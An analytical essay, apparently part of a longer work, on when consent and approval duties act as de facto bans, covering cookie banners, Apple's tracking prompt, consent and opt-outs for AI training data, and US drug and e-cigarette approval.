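*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight versions of a consent pop-up on 40 people as they browsed. Moving the refuse button off the pop-up's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed controls on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the website or sat at its edge made no difference. The sample was small, but the direction of the results agrees with the German experiment. The paper also examined 680 popular British sites that used pop-ups from the five largest suppliers, and found that only 11.8 per cent met a minimal reading of EU law.

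### Apple's prompt

Since April 2021, an iPhone app has had to show a prompt asking for permission before it tracks its user across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote the prompt's main wording, rather than leaving it to the firms that wanted users to agree. The prompt offers two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers had used to recognise the phone. Previously, the identifier was available unless the user found the setting to turn it off.

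PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that advertisers could track 72.6 per cent of American users before Apple's tracking prompt and only 17.9 per cent after it. Analytics firms reported that 60 to 80 per cent of users declined. Meta expected to lose roughly $10 billion in advertising revenue in the following year, and app developers told the British competition authority that their revenue had fallen by around 25 to 30 per cent or more. These revenue figures come from companies with a grievance against Apple, but losses of that size are unsurprising when the trackable audience shrinks by three-quarters.

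Even so, the prompt did not end advertising in apps, and it barely pushed developers towards charging their users. PPC Land summarises a study that the economist Reinhold Kesler revised in July 2026. He compared about 584,000 apps in Apple's store with about 901,000 in Google's, which had no such prompt, from February to December 2021. The prompt raised the share of Apple apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, from a base of 11 per cent. Users did not complain more about advertising in their reviews, so developers do not seem to have made up the loss by showing more ads.

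Kesler thinks developers adjusted to Apple's tracking prompt by collecting other data. Among the apps that survived to 2025, the share disclosing that they collect data tied to an identified user rose from 10.4 to 24.1 per cent. Part of this rise must come from more complete reporting, because many apps had not yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021 and most had by 2025. Better evidence for Kesler's view is that apps launched after the prompt disclose such collection more often than older ones, especially of names and email addresses, which no prompt covers.

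Apple wrote the prompt and also sells advertising, so it isn't neutral. In 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million over the prompt's asymmetric design. Italy's authority fined it another €98.6 million in a case about developers having to ask their users for consent twice.

### What the GDPR did to apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the GDPR's harm. It uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year 1.4 million left, about 1.1 million more than usual, and the number available fell by about a third.

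New launches fell by 47.2 per cent, and the new apps that did appear drew 45.3 per cent less use, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier cohorts had. Because use fell almost as much as launches, the researchers infer that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the missing apps would have been about as good as the rest. On that assumption, they estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps falls by 32 per cent in the long run. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption, and launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by only 40 per cent, which suggests that some of the missing apps were predictable failures. The researchers also had to estimate use from the number of ratings.

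A larger problem is the lack of a control group. The exit rate for apps by EU developers was 42.1 per cent in the year after the GDPR, but the rates for developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. The GDPR covers foreign apps with European users, so it could have contributed to those exits, but the pattern also fits a cause unrelated to Europe.

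A 2022 reply from researchers at the University of Oxford concludes that the paper largely measured Google's removals of outdated apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then removed outdated apps on a scale it had never attempted before. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the total in its store did not fall comparably.

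Google's clean-up probably explains at least part of the exits. It is a much weaker objection to the finding on launches, because Janßen and colleagues show that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The fall in launches began before May 2018, as expected if developers knew the law was coming, though a maturing market could produce the same pattern.

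### Refusals or compliance costs

If the GDPR did drive many apps out, it could have done so in two ways, which need different fixes. If users refuse tracking, the app earns less, which lowers V in the sum V − C − pL. If compliance requires legal advice, a data protection officer and new privacy notices, C rises even if every user agrees. Janßen and colleagues include both effects in their model. An existing app's earnings fall from ρ to ρ − Δ, and the app leaves if that no longer covers the cost of complying. The paper's data on exits do not separate the two causes, but several details point towards compliance costs.

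- In their survey of 650 German developers, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens and 48 per cent of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had dropped an app that was ready to launch.
- The apps that left were tiny. A third of all apps accounted for about 3.3 per cent of use, and a fixed cost of even a few hundred euros would sink a product like that.
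- The wave came in the quarter when the law took effect, before most developers could have learned how their users would answer.
- Among apps that asked for no privacy-sensitive permission, 15.6 per cent left within one quarter, against a normal rate of roughly 4 per cent. Many of those had little to ask their users about. (Among apps that did ask for such permissions, 29.7 per cent left.)

Refusals did hurt developers who stayed. In the survey, 38 per cent of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue, as did almost all who sold data. Fear of penalties also led one developer to remove several small apps "to minimize the risk", citing the unclear legal situation. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates all three effects.

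Studies of websites show refusals more directly, and the effect is modest. Aridor, Che and Salz (2020) used records from a company that tracks visitors for online travel sites, and found that the company could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers after the GDPR. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that page views and online sales recorded by one analytics tool fell by about 12 per cent across roughly a thousand firms. Part of the drop was lost business, and part came from visitors who still came and bought but had refused to let the tool count them. The same three economists found in a separate study that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, but the number recovered by the end of 2018.

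European websites lost perhaps an eighth of their trackable visitors under a law that demands freely given consent, while American iPhone apps lost three-quarters under a rule Apple imposed on its own platform. Europeans are unlikely to care that much less about privacy. A more likely explanation is that the websites wrote their own consent questions, while the apps had to use Apple's prompt.

### Refusing, paying and answering once

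Regulators have tried to make the question fairer. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their French sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. Google soon added a "Reject all" button to its European banners. Fines like these can change the largest sites quickly, but the CNIL can't inspect every banner in France. An Illinois employer faces a greater risk, because any worker can sue for a fixed sum.

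Some sites responded to the refuse button with "consent or pay" offers, under which a visitor either accepts tracking or buys a subscription. Meta introduced one for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023, at €9.99 a month on the web. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against such offers, cites evidence that more than 99 per cent of people accept tracking when the alternative is a fee. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, because Meta did not offer users who refused an equivalent service that used less of their data. Smaller publishers fall outside that act, and for them it is still an open question whether consent is "freely given" when refusing costs money. A newspaper has a fair point that no law obliges it to give its articles away, but if nearly everyone accepts tracking to avoid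 a fee, their answers reveal little except that they dislike paying.

The alternative is to ask people once, through a browser setting that sends every site a signal that the user refuses tracking. An early version, Do Not Track, failed because sites were free to ignore it. California now requires businesses that sell personal data to treat a successor to Do Not Track, the Global Privacy Control signal, as a valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. Another California law will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

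### Where the EU's change stands in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have had to respect consent choices that users set in their browser, and large browser makers would have had four years to provide the setting. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, called it one of the few parts of the package that simplified anything for consumers.

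Member states' governments in the Council of the EU removed the proposal in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes this to intensive lobbying. Germany and France had warned of harm to the European economy, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The effects of Apple's app-tracking prompt give some idea of the harm they feared. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that in September, nineteen digital-rights groups asked the EU institutions to restore the measure.

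On 21 October 2026 the Council settled its negotiating position without it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out the cookie rules. Consent would remain the general rule under Article 5(3), with six exemptions:

- transmitting a message
- providing a service the user has expressly requested
- a site's own anonymous, aggregated audience counts
- audience measurement by media companies, using pseudonymised data
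- technical security
- measuring advertisements that match only the page on display, without profiling

Refusing would take one click, and after a refusal the site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany wanted three. Some banners would clearly disappear. For example, the Council of the EU announced its position in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), whose web page opens with a banner asking permission for cookies that gather "aggregated, anonymous data" about visitors. The new text would probably exempt those cookies.

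None of this is law. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and the camps were still far apart in October (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Even after a deal, the Council's text gives member states 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law.

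### Two objections to relying on consent

Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that requiring firms to get consent moves work from the firms to individuals. The individual must gather the information and decide, and having agreed weakens her claim if something later goes wrong. Lawmakers describe this as giving people control. Corren calls the work the consent burden and wants regulators to estimate it before they adopt a rule, as they already estimate a rule's cost to business.

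Under the Council's four-month rule for cookies, a person who uses 100 websites and refuses tracking on all of them could face 300 banners a year. Under the Commission's six-month rule, she could face 200. With a binding browser signal, she would answer once. The liability half of Corren's argument is weaker in Europe, where the firm must prove that consent was valid.

Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, argue more broadly that American law, from contracts and policing to labour and trade, has relied increasingly on consent over about fifty years. Over the same period, unequal bargaining power, missing information and predictable errors of judgment have made people doubt that consent means much, and political polarisation has made collective agreement harder to reach. Lawmakers can lower the standard of consent, replace consent with another rule, tighten the rules that protect it,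 or change the conditions in which people choose. Levinson and Pozen expect that tightening the consent rules alone will typically fail to protect vulnerable people.

Cookie law fits this account fairly well. After Planet49 outlawed pre-ticked consent boxes, sites hid the refuse button, and when regulators acted against that, sites began charging people who refused. But the wider thesis rests partly on a loss of public confidence in consent, and Levinson and Pozen acknowledge that they know of no polling that measures it. Bietti adds that one person's consent must not significantly harm others, a condition no banner could satisfy. Selinger and Hartzog raise the same objection to consent to face surveillance.

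One reply is that these failures come from loaded questions, and that a neutral question gives people a real choice. Apple's prompt is good evidence for this. Refusing takes one tap, and if 60 to 80 per cent of people refused, then 20 to 40 per cent agreed. An open ban on tracking would have overridden their choice. Lawmakers can also learn from the answers to a neutral question that most people would rather not be tracked, which they could not learn from banners.

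This seems right, but it does not show that the people who tapped "Allow" understood what would happen to their data. Kesler's evidence also suggests that firms turned to kinds of collection that the prompt does not cover, so even a fair question about one identifier decides only what happens to that identifier.

### When a consent duty becomes a ban and when it becomes a ritual

Once people can be asked, the value of the activity depends on the share who say yes. With N people, a value of v for each one who agrees, and an acceptance rate a, the condition for carrying on becomes

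aNv − C − pL > 0

and the break-even rate is (C + pL)/(Nv). Imagine a website with a million visitors a year, for which tracking is worth €0.50 a visitor, and whose compliance costs and expected penalties come to €50,000. It breaks even at 10 per cent.

| Question | Share who accept | Value of tracking | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked boxes, phone users (Utz and colleagues) | 30% | €150,000 | +€100,000 |
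| Apple's prompt, US users (Kraft and colleagues) | 17.9% | €89,500 | +€39,500 |
| Empty boxes (Utz and colleagues) | under 0.1% | under €500 | about −€49,500 |

The rates come from different people in different settings, so the table illustrates the method and does not forecast any site's results. The same calculation also shows how compliance costs can act as a ban on tracking for a small app. With 20,000 users, tracking is worth at most €10,000. If compliance costs €15,000, the developer gives up tracking even when every user agrees to it, and a fairer question would not change that.

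A useful rule of thumb is to estimate the share of people who would accept if refusing were as easy as accepting and silence meant no. If that share is below the break-even rate, and someone other than the firm controls the question and enforces the answer, the consent duty is a de facto ban. If the firm writes the question, can ask again, and can charge people who refuse, it will probably find a wording that clears the break-even rate. The duty is then a formality, and the activity goes on much as before. Consent works as its defenders claim when the question is fair and enough people still accept to make the activity worthwhile.

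By this test, the Council's one-click refusal would mean somewhat fewer people consent to tracking, but most large sites would probably keep tracking because they would still write the banners and could ask again three times a year. Under the Commission's browser signal, websites would not have asked for consent themselves, and those that need more than about a fifth of their visitors to agree might have had to stop tracking.

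## Count the people who must be asked (AI training data)

Unlike a website with a cookie banner, a company that trains an AI model on text and pictures from the internet has usually never dealt with the people who made them. It would also have far more people to ask. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of works used to train a large model in the billions. A company that needed consent would have to find and ask every owner, while under an opt-out rule it would only have to deal with those who object.

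### Ten million works

Suppose a developer wants ten million works, each with a different owner. It costs $20 to find an owner, write to her and record the answer. Three owners in ten reply, and two-thirds of those agree. Under the opt-out duty, 3 per cent of owners object, and each objection costs $5 to process.

| | Consent duty | Opt-out duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owners the developer must deal with | 10 million | 300,000 |
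| Cost of dealing with them | $200 million | $1.5 million |
| Works it may use | 2 million | 9.7 million |
| Cost per usable work | $100 | about 15 cents |

The developer has not yet paid any owner for the work itself. If asking one owner costs c and a share a of owners agree, each usable work costs c/a, so silence raises the cost as much as refusal does. If everyone replied and two-thirds still agreed, the figure would fall from $100 to $30. Even that is far more than a typical web page is worth to a developer, since one page among billions barely changes the model. The developer can work around a single refusal, so the obstacle is the cost of asking, as it was for the drivers in Calabresi and Melamed's example who would have had to bargain with every pedestrian.

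The estimate depends most on the assumption that each work has its own owner. If 200 publishers and picture agencies held the rights to all ten million works, and a deal with each took $50,000 of lawyers' time, asking would cost $10 million, or a dollar a work. The relevant number is therefore how many owners there are, or how many people can sign for them. The 3 per cent objection rate is invented too, and a low rate would be weak evidence of what owners want because, as with the pre-ticked cookie box, everyone who never noticed the question is counted as not objecting.

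### The European opt-out and how crawlers detect it

EU copyright law uses an opt-out system. Article 4 of *Measures to Adapt Exceptions and Limitations to the Digital and Cross-Border Environment*, a part of the 2019 copyright directive, requires member states to let anyone copy works for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in them. The copier must have lawful access and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The permission does not cover works whose owners have expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Courts in Hamburg have held that the exception covers copying pictures to build a training dataset.

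Websites usually signal a copyright opt-out with robots.txt, a small file listing the crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) they want to keep out. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such opt-outs. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to follow other suitable protocols, but nobody has settled which ones. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* describes several competing standards, each with its own vocabulary. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, officials gathered views on a list of agreed protocols from December 2025 to January 2026. The European Commission (2026) was still working on the list in July 2026.

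The gap matters because robots.txt applies to a web address rather than to a work. A photographer can use it to keep crawlers off her own site, but not off a newspaper site that bought her picture or a blog that copied it. It also has no effect on copies that crawlers have already made. An objection written in plain words may not work either. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court held that an objection in a picture agency's terms of use had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place.

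In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) calls the European arrangement balanced because developers need not license "every single piece of content" and owners keep control. He adds that it works only with clear criteria and standardised rights reservations, which Europe lacks.

### Britain considers the opt-out and drops it

British law has no such exception for commercial training, so a company that copies protected works in the UK for that purpose generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, allowing data mining freely, or allowing it with an opt-out, which it preferred. Only 3 per cent of respondents backed the opt-out, while 81 per cent wanted licences in all cases. Many of the 11,520 responses repeated template letters from campaign groups, so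 the percentages reflect who mobilised more than what the public thinks.

Creators expected that few of them would manage to opt out of AI training. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called the task "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large bodies of work. Several model developers feared that opting out would become so easy that the exception would have little effect. An opt-out duty would leave developers almost free if the creators are right, but if the developers are right it would work much like a consent duty, because they would again need licences for the most valuable material. The UK government said it could not tell which would happen, and on 18 March 2026 it announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward.

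Little has replaced the opt-out that Britain scrapped. In August the government responded to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, saying it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, had to write to ask which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). A week later *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported a leaked Australian plan for much the same opt-out.

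Britain in effect has a consent duty, but it has stopped very little. The large firms told the government that they train their models abroad, usually in the United States. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that an image model trained abroad was not an infringing copy because nothing showed that it contained Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. For now, the duty mostly burdens smaller British companies that adapt existing models with specialist data and cannot easily do that work abroad.

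### The claim that asking would end training

Developers have made their case more strongly than Biga does. OpenAI wrote in evidence to a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Nick Clegg, until recently Meta's head of global affairs, said in May 2025 that requiring permission first would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight" if only Britain did it.

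OpenAI's sentence is about using copyrighted work, which a company can do with a licence. It is therefore an argument against requiring consent only if companies can't get licences at the necessary scale. Clegg's sentence is about one country acting alone. He may well be right about that, though the reason is that companies can move training to another country.

AI companies can get licences for some material. Reddit, a discussion site, has licensed its users' posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI. A single agreement can cover the writing of millions of people because Reddit's terms of service had already given it the right to pass their posts on, though accepting those terms may not amount to agreeing to AI training. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the UK government that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active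 talks to do so.

Licences cost more when each author has to agree personally. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked authors one by one whether an AI company could train on their books for three years, and offered $2,500 a title as the author's share. On those terms, ten million books would cost $25 billion in authors' shares alone. Books are unusually valuable text, so the web in general can't be priced at the same rate. The Publishers' Association also cites a report that developers spend only 0.1 per cent of their budgets on licences, which leaves room to pay more, but they can't license an abandoned blog at any price if they can't find its owner.

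### Models trained on openly licensed text

A developer can avoid asking anyone by using only works whose owners have given everyone permission or whose copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and Wikipedia.

Websites often repost other people's work under a licence they have no right to grant, so the team checked the thousand largest web domains in its sample by hand and dropped whole collections whose licence labels it did not trust. Cleaning the data and removing duplicates cut the eight terabytes to about 1.8.

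The team then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one on a trillion tokens, or word pieces, and the other on two trillion. The table compares them with Meta's Llama models of the same size and training budget, which were trained on unlicensed text, and with Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval consists of programming problems. The average covers all eleven tests the team used.

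| Model | Tokens in training | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, smaller run | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma, larger run | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

A team using only open text matched Meta's small models of 2023. That is enough to reject the claim that a consent duty would end all language models, but it does not settle OpenAI's claim, which was about leading models.

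Kandpal and colleagues link the poor HellaSwag scores to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport. This text has the most scattered owners, few of whom have ever thought about a licence.

The quantity of open text is also a limit. The smaller run repeated some sources six times, and the larger one up to sixteen times. At the team's conversion rate, 1.8 terabytes is about 460 billion tokens, and Qwen3's training used nearly 80 times as many. Some of Qwen3's lead must come from the extra computing alone, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the data. The supply of open text is growing, since about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later. Still, the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of Qwen3 8B, and a developer limited to open text would probably have struggled to build them without buying much more text.

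### Italy blocks ChatGPT and lets it back

Personal data raises the same difficulty under a different law. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using information about people, and text from the web contains a lot of it. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a firm use the data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who may then object.

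OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault showed some users the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It said, among other reasons, that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for training on it. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

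In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the training, give people a way to object even if they had never used ChatGPT, and base the training on either consent or legitimate interests. It chose legitimate interests, added the notice, an objection form and an age check, and restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks. If the Garante had accepted only consent, OpenAI would have needed it from everyone in Italy whose name appears on a public web page, and the block could hardly have ended.

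The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for not properly informing users (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it in full on 18 March 2026.

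The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. Its judgment rests entirely on jurisdiction, according to Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the inquiry began, but it opened one in Ireland before the Garante decided the case, and under the GDPR the authority in a company's main EU base normally leads on cross-border cases. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Italian decision the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so the annulment leaves no penalty in place. The 2023 emergency order had still changed OpenAI's practices within a month.

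### Meta in Europe and Brazil

In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, relying on legitimate interests rather than consent and offering an objection form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of its lead regulator, the Irish data protection authority. That December the EU's data protection authorities agreed that legitimate interests could justify training, depending on the case. Meta sent out new notices in April 2025, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the plan. Training on adults' public posts began on 27 May, eleven months later than planned.

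Brazil both stopped training and let it resume more quickly. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day, and Meta switched off its generative AI features in the country. At the end of August the authority let training resume after Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and temporarily leave out posts by under-18s.

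Meta's users have accounts and look at its screens every day, so asking them all for consent would have cost it almost nothing. Their number therefore does not explain why Meta avoided asking. The risk was that they would refuse. A survey that noyb commissioned in Germany in 2025 found that only about 7 per cent of Meta's users wanted it to use their data for AI. Noyb is a party to the dispute, but the figure is not far from what neutral questions about tracking would lead one to expect. A consent duty would thus have removed most of the material from Meta's own users through refusals, as Apple's prompt did. The people whom those users write about and photograph are in the same position as the passers-by in front of a Ring doorbell.

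### When an objection reaches a trained model

A duty to honour opt-outs can come close to a ban if enough owners opt out, and those who do tend to own the material that developers want most. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that robots.txt files had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in one widely used web dataset, but more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

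The rule is harsher if an objection also covers copies already made. Robots.txt only prevents future copying. In the British consultation, many rights holders wanted a reservation to apply whenever and wherever somebody had copied the work, including copies already in a developer's datasets. OpenAI replied that every training run would then need new legal checks, "creating a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

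Retraining is the expensive part. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly for each work, and nobody can reliably identify and remove one work's contribution afterwards. The sure way to remove a work is to retrain the model without it. Suppose a model earns $400 million a year after running costs, and retraining it costs $50 million. If the developer may collect objections and retrain once a year, it keeps $350 million. If each objection must take effect within a month, the GDPR's normal deadline for responding to a request, the developer may have to retrain twelve times a year. That would cost $600 million, more than the model earns, so the developer would give it up.

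The number of objectors then hardly matters. If one owner in ten thousand objects each year, ten million works produce a thousand objections, with at least one in almost every month. An opt-out duty of that kind gives each owner nearly a veto.

No regulator seems to have imposed such a rule on a large language model, but parts of it exist. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. That was a penalty for past conduct, not a response to individual objections. In *GEMA v OpenAI* a Munich court treated song lyrics in a chatbot's answers as evidence that the model had memorised them, and a copyright owner could use that reasoning to argue that the model itself contains an unlawful copy. To keep an opt-out duty workable, drafters can apply each objection to the next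 scheduled training run and require the developer to filter the work out of the model's answers until then.

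## Find out who must prove safety (medicines and e-cigarettes)

A developer who needed consent for AI training data might have to ask millions of people, but a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to ask only the FDA. Under prior approval, the obstacle is usually producing enough evidence. The outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is missing or unclear, and on what happens if the authority never answers. American drug law changed on both points between 1938 and 1962.

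### How the burden moved

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the mixture, and the main charge the government could bring was that the product was called an "elixir" but contained no alcohol.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The agency then had 60 days, which it could extend to 180, to find a problem and object. If it did not, the application took effect and the company could start selling.

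In September 1960 the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She declared the application incomplete, and each time the company sent more material the 60-day review period started again. The drug was still unapproved in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe limb defects in newborn babies. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, although Richardson-Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for a supposed trial. The law barely regulated such trials.

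The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 reversed the default, so that a new drug could go on sale only after the FDA approved it. The maker had to show that the drug was safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it worked. If the studies are inconclusive, the drug cannot be sold. The amendments also gave the FDA control over tests on people and required researchers to get the subjects' consent, with some exceptions.

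### From first test to approval

A company begins with laboratory and animal tests and then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the trial may start. The company can therefore still begin a trial without explicit approval, when a few closely watched volunteers are at risk, but it needs that approval to sell the drug, when millions of patients might be.

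*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the trade association BIO and two data firms, tracked drugs through this process from 2011 to 2020. The last column applies the study's success rates to 100 drugs entering human trials.

| Step | What the company does | Average time | Share that moves on | Drugs left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Tests safety and dose, usually on 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years | 52.0% | 52 |
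| Phase 2 | Looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | Compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 57.8% | 9 |
| FDA review | Submits all the evidence and asks for approval | 1.3 years | 90.6% | 8 |

About 91 of the 92 failures happen before the FDA decides on approval, usually because the drug does not work well enough, proves unsafe or looks unprofitable. A company that reaches the FDA's decision will probably get approval.

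Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. Mulcahy and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 and put the median at $708 million and the mean at $1.3 billion. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated $2.6 billion from confidential figures supplied by ten drug companies. Both studies include the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. The FDA's fee for an application with clinical data is small by comparison, at about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026.

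These sums would stop almost any other activity, but a successful drug can earn billions under patent, and the FDA's drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024. The requirement comes closer to a de facto ban where the market is small. In the decade before 1983, companies brought only about ten treatments for rare diseases to the US market. Congress then kept the requirement for proof but raised V, the value of the activity to the company, by offering tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, and hundreds of treatments followed.

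### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) made the best-known case that the 1962 amendments did more harm than good, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the prescription market two years earlier. When he entered the market figures for the years after 1962, the equation predicted that introductions would have stayed near their old level, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

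He also asked whether patients had gained by avoiding worthless drugs. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and sales would have fallen faster than sales of drugs launched under the stricter law. He found little sign of this. He estimated that, overall, the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

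One objection is that introductions of new drugs peaked in the late 1950s and were already falling when Congress acted. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, told Congress in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable. Thalidomide had presumably also made companies more cautious, regardless of the law. An equation fitted to fifteen years of data from one country cannot separate the law's effect from these other influences.

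Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which until the 1970s did not require proof that drugs worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So something other than the amendments was making drugs harder to discover in both countries, and American regulation perhaps doubled the cost of each new drug on top of that. This seems a better estimate than Peltzman's, though the effect is still large.

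His claim about useless drugs has held up less well. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had finished reviewing most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 (31 per cent) not effective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years, so sales were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

### The test for a new e-cigarette

In the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, Congress explicitly banned cigarettes that taste of anything but tobacco or menthol. For new tobacco products, the Act instead requires approval before sale. The FDA must refuse an application unless the maker shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In deciding this, the FDA must weigh the chance that existing users will quit against the chance that other people will start.

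Suppose that s smokers switch to a product and each gains g in health, while y young people take up nicotine because of it and each loses h. The product helps the public if

sg − yh > 0

For flavoured products the FDA asks for more. It compares them with tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, which also help smokers to quit but appeal much less to teenagers. Writing f for the flavoured product and t for the tobacco-flavoured one, the condition becomes roughly

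(s_f − s_t)g > (y_f − y_t)h
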